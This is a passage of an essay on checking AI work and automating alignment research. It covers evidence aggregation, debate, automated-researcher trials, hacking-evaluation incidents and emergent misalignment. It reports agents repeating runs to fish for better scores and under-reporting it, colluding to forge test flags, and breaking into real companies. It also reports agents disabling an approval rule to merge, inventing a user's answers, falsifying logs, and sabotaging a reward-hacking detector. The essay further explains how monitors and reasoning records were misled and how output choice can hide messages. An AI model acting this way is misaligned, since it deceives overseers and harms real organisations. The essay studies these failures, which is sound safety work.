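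The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. If each of its 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the whole proof would have less than a one-in-20-million chance of being sound. People can trust it anyway because the kernel checked every step and how the steps fit together. They don't need to read the thousands of intermediate results. If one of these was not what its author meant to state, either the rest of the proof would still follow from it or the kernel would reject the proof.

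The fifth premise can therefore hold completely, even for something very large. But somebody has to state what the whole must do, and the contract for each part has to cover everything the other parts rely on. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state, but *The Verification Horizon* notes that in long software projects the specification barely constrains the details, so no test suite written in advance can cover them. The Qwen team instead uses an AI to explore the finished code and compare it with the specification. Using its judgements to select training examples worked better than selecting them at random, but the team describes it as only an approximate check.

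AI-built projects also often lack a standard written by someone other than the AI, or have one that the AI doesn't use. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that misreads a specification will write tests with the same misreading. One model, working on an email server, reversed the order of a command's inputs to match a test it had written, even though the official standard was in its workspace. Successful attempts at the same steps more often used an independent check, such as an established test suite or the behaviour of the original program. C has a published standard and decades of test programs, which helps explain why Claude's compiler did so well, but a company's new product has neither.

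AI can help write the missing contracts. Newman and colleagues found that the measures developers considered most useful included organisational support for review, such as writing down knowledge that teams had left implicit, and more checking by authors before they submit a change. People could then read the contracts instead of the code, which would take far less time. They would still have to notice when a contract was missing, because the thief with the unlocked phone could take the account even if both of the website's features had complete, proven contracts.

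## Research conclusions built from results that each check out

Engineers can join a hundred proved parts into a proved program because they can state exactly what each part guarantees and what the whole must do. Researchers can rarely be that exact. Suppose ten sound experiments all suggest that a new AI model is safe to release. Somebody still has to decide how much confidence the ten justify together, and no proof checker can check that decision.

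Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining the evidence is itself hard to supervise, so a developer could reach a badly wrong verdict even if every experiment were correct. They assume the AI agents doing the research are not scheming, and ask whether the agents and the people reviewing them could still be confident and wrong.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose a developer thinks its new model is as likely as not to be scheming, then reads ten papers that each give evidence that it is not. Each paper alone would halve the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, together they lower the odds from 1:1 to 1:1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

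Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory that an AI behaves as it does because training has picked out one of the many characters it learned from human text. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers are worthless and the developer is back at 50%. If the developer has read everything and still sees a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, then

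$$P(\text{scheming}) = 0.8 \times \frac{1}{1025} + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 10\%$$

This is about a hundred times the first figure, although none of the papers contains a mistake. Even a thousand more papers of the same kind would leave it at about 10%, because it comes almost entirely from the second term. An eleventh paper that halved the odds without relying on the theory would reduce the 10% to about 5%. Evidence that cut the chance of the theory being wrong from 20% to 5% would instead reduce the 10% to 2.6%.

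The 20% doesn't come from the ten papers, because each assumes the theory is true. People have to estimate it, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. They can't correct the estimate by releasing the model and seeing what happens, because that could cause the disaster they want to prevent.

Real evidence has more complicated dependences than this. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Three papers can also be dependent as a group when no two of them are related. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A reviewer who compared papers two at a time would miss this kind of dependence. New abilities can create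 dependences too. If the next model learns to influence its own training, every result that relies on its being unable to do so fails at the same time.

A developer could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI picks them out of thousands, the developer has to trust its choice. Some safety engineers have proposed using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records which findings depend on which assumptions and how strongly. A computer can then do the arithmetic above for any number of papers, but it accounts only for the dependencies that somebody thought to include in the diagram.

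### Judgement calls inside checkable tasks

Jacob Pfau, who wrote the paper with Bowkis, made a related argument to Leike. He said people can trust science because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of a field's research, much of that protection would disappear.

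Pfau added that nobody can inspect the judgement separately from the checkable work. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Such a choice can be as small as a file name. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The code would run correctly, but the model might behave well only because it had seen the name.

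Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time. When reviewers noticed the models repeating a mistake, they could tell the models to avoid it. He thought most of the small judgement calls don't matter much. He also conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points in the plan to automate alignment research.

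Leike is probably right about most of the choices, since a chart's layout seldom changes a conclusion. But reviewers have to spot the few that do matter, and they usually see only the finished result, not the alternatives the agent didn't choose. Instructing models to avoid a mistake also works only if reviewers recognise it as a mistake. For example, nineteenth-century physicists could not have told an AI to stop assuming that the aether existed, because they assumed it too.

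### Breaking the verdict into smaller questions

If a question is too hard for people to judge, they could try splitting it into easier ones. Several methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, are based on this idea. In one of these methods, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. One breaks its argument into steps, and the other disputes one of them. The first then breaks that step into smaller ones, and they continue until the disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle.

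The person follows only one path through the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is necessary because an argument short enough for an AI to write and check can become impossibly long when spelled out in steps a person could judge.

Following one path works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2020 (*Debate update*). They fixed several problems but could not fix one, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

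For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, but suppose the judge can't follow that test. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten assertions is false, but working out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that at this size.

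If only one range contains a divisor, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten more. After three rounds, the opponent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having chosen the range with the error every time. The judge can't just believe an opponent who insists there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

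In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, another of Bowkis's co-authors, and two colleagues proposed an answer called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the error and instead gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no divisor. Even if it treated the ranges as independent, the chance that all ten assertions were true would be only 35%. The prover can't reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong, because it can't locate the divisor either.

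Irving and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate using about as much computing power as its opponent. The main condition is that a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose an honest prover offers a valid argument with 100 steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. The argument then looks only 37% likely to be sound, so the prover has to find an argument that is less sensitive to small errors, which some true claims may not have.

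The proof doesn't solve the problem of the ten papers. In a paper Irving co-wrote the following year, Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, still can't combine correlated evidence satisfactorily. Debate deals with arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. In a safety assessment, the answer to each smaller question is a probability, and the overall answer depends on how those probabilities are related.

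Some of the smaller questions would also still require judgement. For example, experts could easily disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large new one. Splitting up the assessment would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research.

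### Research that a benchmark can score

Developers can avoid some of these judgements by giving AI agents research questions that a score can settle. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on such a question at Anthropic. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stood in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. The score was

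$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the new method} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy with true answers} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

where "accuracy with true answers" is what the strong model achieves if its training uses the correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and training on true answers would give 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of questions about which chatbot reply people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

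The agents also found ways to raise the score that the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model. Agents trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. They also changed one submitted answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. A dishonest worker could reconstruct the secret list in Freivalds' check in much the same way. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others.

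Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other kinds of task. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, within the margin of error. They suspect they applied the method badly. Either way, the 0.97 showed that a method worked on two small models and one type of question, which isn't enough to conclude that it would help people supervise an AI smarter than they are.

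Anthropic's next trial had stronger safeguards. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to improve the models' scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and the models were also tested on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. Before each training run, the agent had to write down its method, and it could not change the description after seeing the result.

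The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour, and all ten beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. They also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on the seven behaviours that people had submitted ideas for. That comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its behaviour.

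In the trial, a set of results contained information that no single result did. To check that the training had not damaged a model's other skills, the researchers rejected any method that caused a clear drop on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. All ten of the best methods passed, but scores for following instructions fell with every one, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own could have been chance, because the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points.

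If the training had no effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of all ten showing a drop would be about one in a thousand. The evidence is weaker than that because the tests all used the same 200 prompts and some used the same model, but the pattern still suggests that the training lowered performance. The researchers acknowledge that their test can rule out a collapse in a skill but can't show that the skill is unchanged.

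They also say that their success may not extend to open-ended research. An agent can't improve a score for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to measure, so a model could do well on all ten behaviours and still be unsafe. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive much more training.

### Research in which agents draw the conclusions

Other trials left more judgement to the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. People who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

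The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it concluded that no internal signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent's experiments could all have been correct without supporting its conclusion. The other question was about the characters that AI models adopt. The agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches, but settled on one after five hours.

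An AI reviewer had already pointed out, in its last review, that six failed signals didn't establish that none would work. Over many rounds of criticism, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design. The AI reviews covered many of the same problems as the human ones, but listed the fatal flaws among lots of minor ones. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one. An outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

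These results support part of Leike's reply to Pfau. The reviewers found the few decisions that caused most of the problems, such as relying on small, hand-picked datasets. But they had spent months on the same questions, and few people who review AI research will know the subject that well. The agents also weren't hiding anything. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favored their own approach. There were only two papers, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

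*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial by Epoch AI in which agents were less candid. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the resulting methods with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

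Both models nevertheless reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. They had repeated almost identical training runs and used the luckier results. Suppose a method is useless but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then show, on average, a gain of about 1.5 points. A checker that recalculated that score would find it accurate, but readers would be misled because the other nine are missing.

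Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both also presented ideas from earlier research as new. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

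With a complete record of every run, a program could easily catch this trick by counting the repeats. The record would help less with the leap from six failed signals to the conclusion that no signal works, because the evidence there was already visible.

The trials are weak evidence of how good agents will be at research next year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newer models did better when Epoch tried them on its task, but their training data probably included the human invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on that invention and didn't disclose where the method came from. Better agents may stop making the mistakes that these reviewers caught, and the reviewers will then have to look for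 subtler ones.

### Starting with the research that people can check

To address these difficulties, Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that experiments can check and using it to improve judgements of the rest. For instance, agents could measure how often debate leads a judge to the right answer, or build tools that show what a model is computing internally. They could also study when good behaviour on one kind of task carries over to another.

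He offers two reasons for optimism. Agents only need to match the best human researchers at first, and people already have some ability to recognise good human research. The same difficulties also slow efforts to automate other sciences and make AI more capable, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. He sees limits to both. People trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to do it well, and they may not know this about an AI. The commercial solutions could come too late, after AI has started to improve very quickly.

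Anthropic's trials are good evidence that the first stage can work for some questions. Using experiments to improve judgement is harder. One reader of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology. Published experiments seemed to disagree about whether nerve cells take roughly 1 or 10 milliseconds to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and both measurements were repeatable. According to the reader, the shorter one recorded how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, not how quickly it was reabsorbed. Repeating the experiments would not have revealed this, because people were mistaken about what they were measuring.

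Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The reader agreed that people can usually verify a flaw once an AI points it out. But people have no similar way to verify an AI's report that nothing is missing. Christiano's proposal for software security has the same gap.

People can at least measure how often an AI or a review method misses something by testing it on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources: problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research finished too recently for the model to have learned the outcome. If debate helps non-experts reach the experts' answers more often, that is evidence that debate improves judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Agents could practise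 combining evidence by forecasting groups of related events, where treating the events as independent would lower their scores.

This kind of work could help the developer with ten papers more than another hundred papers like them would. Agents could test the shared theory directly, by working out what it predicts about today's models and looking for cases where it fails. If the theory held up, the developer could lower the 20%, and with it the risk. But the developer needs the theory to hold for the next model, and somebody still has to judge how strongly its success on today's models suggests that it will.

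## What a correct output does not show

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent what a rival will charge for a kettle next month. The agent answers £31 and turns out to be right. It may have worked this out from old price lists, or it may have broken into the rival's computers. The answer is the same either way, so the shop can't find out which happened by checking it.

Even a perfect check on an answer does not show what the AI did to get it, why the AI picked it over others that would have passed, or whether anyone understands it. These gaps count against the argument's sixth premise, that nothing beyond the output needs overseeing.

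### Break-ins during scored tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a computer set up for the purpose, and a program can instantly check whether the flag is correct.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's first three cases. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. A misconfiguration left the models online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third company's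 application and stopped when it realised the target was real.

The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review the records of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth case, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

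OpenAI's agents did more damage, and did it when they already had the right answers. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, which served as the answers, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

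They did this because they had read a paper about the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They mainly hoped to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI is now using more graders that check how an agent reached its answer. But the agents thought they already faced such a grader, which gave them a reason to hide what they had done. OpenAI also now rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, which seems to address the cause more directly. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

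These conditions were unusual because the developers had told the models to hack and had removed the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Newer models may also behave better. When Anthropic recreated one of its cases in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

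### Skipped reviews in ordinary coding

Milder misconduct also occurs in everyday work. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge checked whether the agents overstated their success or weakened a review of their work without permission, and found severe cases of each in nearly 2% of sessions.

In one session, the project's rules required somebody to approve any change to the main version of the software. The agent's change had passed its tests. The agent told the user it was merging the change, switched off the approval rule, merged, and switched the rule back on. Anyone who later checked only the tests and the settings would have found nothing wrong.

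In another session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and record the decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank replies. The agent invented the user's answers and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow.

The 2% figures are rough. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to weaken, so the rate could be higher in companies that review everything.

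### Choosing among answers that all pass

Most specifications allow more than one answer. If a million rotas satisfy the hospital's rules, the AI decides which one the nurses get, and it could give the same nurse the best shifts every month without breaking a rule. It could also use its choice to send a message. Since a million is about 2^20, the choice of rota can convey about 20 yes-or-no answers to someone who knows the code.

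Cryptographers worried for decades that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had exploited this kind of freedom. Much of the encryption on the web relies on elliptic curves, which are equations such as

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod{p}$$

where p is a fixed prime number and b determines which curve it is. Some values of b give curves that an attacker can break. In 2000 the standards agency NIST published a set of curves, each with a number called a seed. Anyone can put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, and confirm that the result leads to b.

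The published curves pass this check, which shows that nobody chose a weak curve first and then worked backwards to a seed. But the NSA, which supplied the seeds, could have tried different seeds until it found one that led to a weak curve. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, this would have taken about a million tries. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analyses this problem, assuming that the supplier can offer any curve that meets the public's criteria.

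The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). People had some reason for suspicion, because the agency put a backdoor in another standard, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Most specialists still trusted the curves because they thought it implausible that the NSA knew of a weakness that outside researchers had not found for so long.

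In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used Claude to find out where the seeds came from. An ordinary random number generator had produced them, starting from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. For example, the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd that the generator produces when it starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

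This greatly reduces the number of seeds the NSA could have tried. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or 2^26. About half of the usable seeds from the generator are missing from the standard, and nobody knows why. To allow for this, Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could have picked any of the first 16 candidates for each starting time:

$$2^{26} \times 2^4 = 2^{30} \approx 1 \text{ billion}$$

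Critics had described an attack that relied on choosing from about 2^70 seeds. With only 2^30 seeds, the chance of finding a suitable curve would have been about one in a trillion. The NSA could still have found a curve with a weakness shared by one curve in a million, but outside researchers would also have been more likely to discover a weakness that common.

The agency could have avoided the suspicion by leaving itself nothing to choose. Taking the seed from a well-known number, as a group called Brainpool did in 2005 with π and e, still leaves some freedom. A supplier who can pick from ten famous numbers, ten places to start reading the digits and ten ways to turn them into a seed has a thousand curves to choose from, each with a natural-sounding explanation. A public dice roll removes that freedom if the supplier has already fixed every other detail. As in Freivalds' check, the random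 choice has to come last, because a supplier who already knew the result could adjust the other details to suit it.

The hospital could similarly replace the nurses' names with random numbers before the AI sees the problem. The AI would still choose the rota, but it wouldn't know whom it was favouring unless the nurses' requests revealed who they were. If the hospital instead asked for the first valid rota in some fixed order, the AI would have no choice to make. But the clerk would have to confirm that no earlier rota was valid, which can be as hard as confirming that no valid rota exists.

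These methods suit small, separate choices such as a seed. A long program contains thousands of choices, and a programmer can't make them at random because some options make the program much better than others.

### Proofs that nobody has learned from

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on the blog of one of them, Terence Tao. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when for mathematicians it is only a proxy for understanding.

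According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, the medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one usually takes new ideas, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn them. The medallists say companies have rushed out some solutions without leaving time to extract the ideas or credit earlier work.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proofs, as it does with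 some human ones.

Nguyen is right that people can still study a proof, and certification at least spares them from spending years on a false one. His comparison is weaker, because each part of the human classification had an author who understood it at the time, whereas Lean can accept a proof even if no one has ever understood any of it.

This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it could matter for later checks, because it took experts to notice that OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem was too weak. The medallists also point out that students learn to do research by working on problems. If AI leaves fewer people with that training, fewer will be able to tell whether a formal statement means what it should, and Lean will be less useful even if its kernel is flawless.

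### Limiting access and reading records

Restricting what an AI can access prevents many side effects without anyone having to judge its motives. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An AI that proves theorems needs almost no outside access, so isolating it barely hinders its work.

The barrier then becomes part of the trusted base, and a capable AI may get through it. OpenAI's agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that their isolated environments used to install software. Many jobs also can't be done from behind a barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

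When an AI needs access, people can record what it does. The record has to be out of the AI's reach, because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found that in about 7% of the records it examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The attempts were small experiments and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigators did not see agents alter the original records.

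Somebody also has to act on what the records show. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, but staff decided the test did not need to stop.

People who check an AI's records may still have to trust an AI to read them. METR's investigation had three people, six days on site and more than a thousand very long records, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One record showed an agent using stolen login details and a misleading description to submit a malicious change. The AI that read this record did not make clear that the agent's behavior was deceptive, and a second AI suggested that the first might have overstated how serious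 it was. The investigators had no specific evidence that either AI had deliberately played it down.

People can misread records too. In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, a claim that appeared repeatedly in the model's written reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed this case because they treated the written claim that nothing real was at stake as true.

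Deciding from a long record whether an AI behaved recklessly takes more judgment than checking whether a flag is correct. Some questions about conduct do have clear-cut answers, such as whether the AI contacted any computer outside an approved list. A program can answer that from network records without reading the AI's explanations.

A list of this kind can't catch misuse of access that the AI is supposed to have. The coding agent that switched off the approval rule had permission to change the project's settings. The owner could have withheld that permission if the agent's job didn't require it. Otherwise, the owner would have had to rely on the agent's restraint, or on someone noticing from the record that the rule had briefly been off.

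## Whether good behaviour on checked tasks carries over to judgement tasks

For a year, the hospital's AI has produced rotas that satisfy every rule, and it has never tampered with the program that checks them. The director now asks it whether to close the maternity ward. No program can check the answer, and the effects of a closure would take years to show. She is tempted to trust the AI's answer because of its record with the rotas.

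Both the AI's skill and its disposition to do what the director wants would have to carry over from that record. The skill may not, because weighing up a ward closure is quite different from fitting nurses into shifts. The disposition matters because the director wants the AI's best judgement, even if a more agreeable answer would please her more. An AI could have one without the other. It could give its candid view of the closure and be wrong, or it could have good reason to think the closure is a mistake and still recommend it because she seems to favour it.

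### Whether skill spreads

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects skill to spread to tasks that models weren't trained on. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he compares today's training with the early history of language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text, much of it fiction, and getting better at that text did little to improve its grasp of other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers started with mathematics competitions, added programming and are now adding many other tasks. They hope that with enough variety, skills will spread by themselves, so they aren't trying to cover every skill.

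Patel objected that if models generalised well, it shouldn't matter so much which tasks can be checked. Amodei replied that he already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He is very confident about programming but has a little doubt about unverifiable tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

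Bowkis and colleagues respond directly to this interview. They agree that models already write well, but they class writing as a fuzzy task that people can judge. Developers can therefore use people's opinions of a model's writing to train it, which explains the success better than skill carrying over from mathematics does. The same method would fail on hard-to-supervise tasks because the model would learn people's mistakes.

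The DeepSeek model supports their reply, because heavy training on mathematics and programming left it weak at writing until DeepSeek also trained it on predicted preferences. Amodei could answer that DeepSeek's tasks were too narrow, as GPT-1's training text was. A fair test of his claim would need a model trained on a very wide range of checkable tasks but not on opinions about open-ended work. Leading developers train on both, so we can't tell from their models' success which kind of training produced it.

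Jacob Pfau, in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, worries that skill will carry over less well as models improve. Mathematicians have written both proofs and explanations of those proofs, so a model can learn from these examples how the two relate. Once models work on problems beyond what people have done, there will be fewer such examples, and developers will depend more on asking people which output they prefer.

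### True tasks and training proxies

Developers who want skill to carry over to other tasks can choose the training task for that purpose. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the job people want done, from the training proxy, which is a related job that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two seem closely related because an AI that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models lie.

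But the proxy is no better than the tests it is built on. If existing tests catch models that state falsehoods but miss models that leave out inconvenient facts, an AI could predict every result perfectly and then design experiments that also miss these omissions. Its developers would see its predictions improve but couldn't tell whether its experiments had improved too. To measure that, they would have to judge its experiments before and after the training, and if they could do this reliably, they would have little need for a proxy.

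Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when a proxy will work, or they could get better at judging the true task, perhaps with AI help, and use those judgements to test the proxy.

Researchers can also study the problem on questions with known answers, by hiding the answers from the method being tested. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* with several methods for finding which statements a model represents as true. One method trains a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's internal activity as input, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers then apply the probe to harder material. Other methods use no answers and look for judgements that are consistent with one another.

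These methods can do well on school mathematics problems under ideal conditions. Canavan and colleagues made the conditions more realistic in three ways:

- They used data with a second conspicuous feature. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up whether a claim leaned left or right, although the prompt asked whether it was true.
- They made the examples lopsided. When methods had to spot malicious computer commands after seeing few or no malicious examples, those that learned without answers did badly.
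- They mixed in questions with no right answer. Many methods were as confident about political values as about arithmetic, and one ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

Combining methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all three. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so newer ones might do better. A more lasting problem is that the researchers could see these failures only because they had the answers. If someone used the same methods on a question that nobody can answer, a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

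Leike admitted in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He tentatively suggested that longer reasoning may not help on the fuzzy tasks for which the team has answers, which would have left its techniques little to improve. If so, the team's results reflect its test questions more than whether skill can spread.

### Cheating that spread beyond code

A disposition learned on checked tasks can spread to other tasks, and in the best-known example the disposition was a bad one. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They took a model that had not yet had safety training and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in invented documents or in the prompt. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then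 trained the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where such tricks worked.

As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same time, it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful goals of its own, and it cooperated with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

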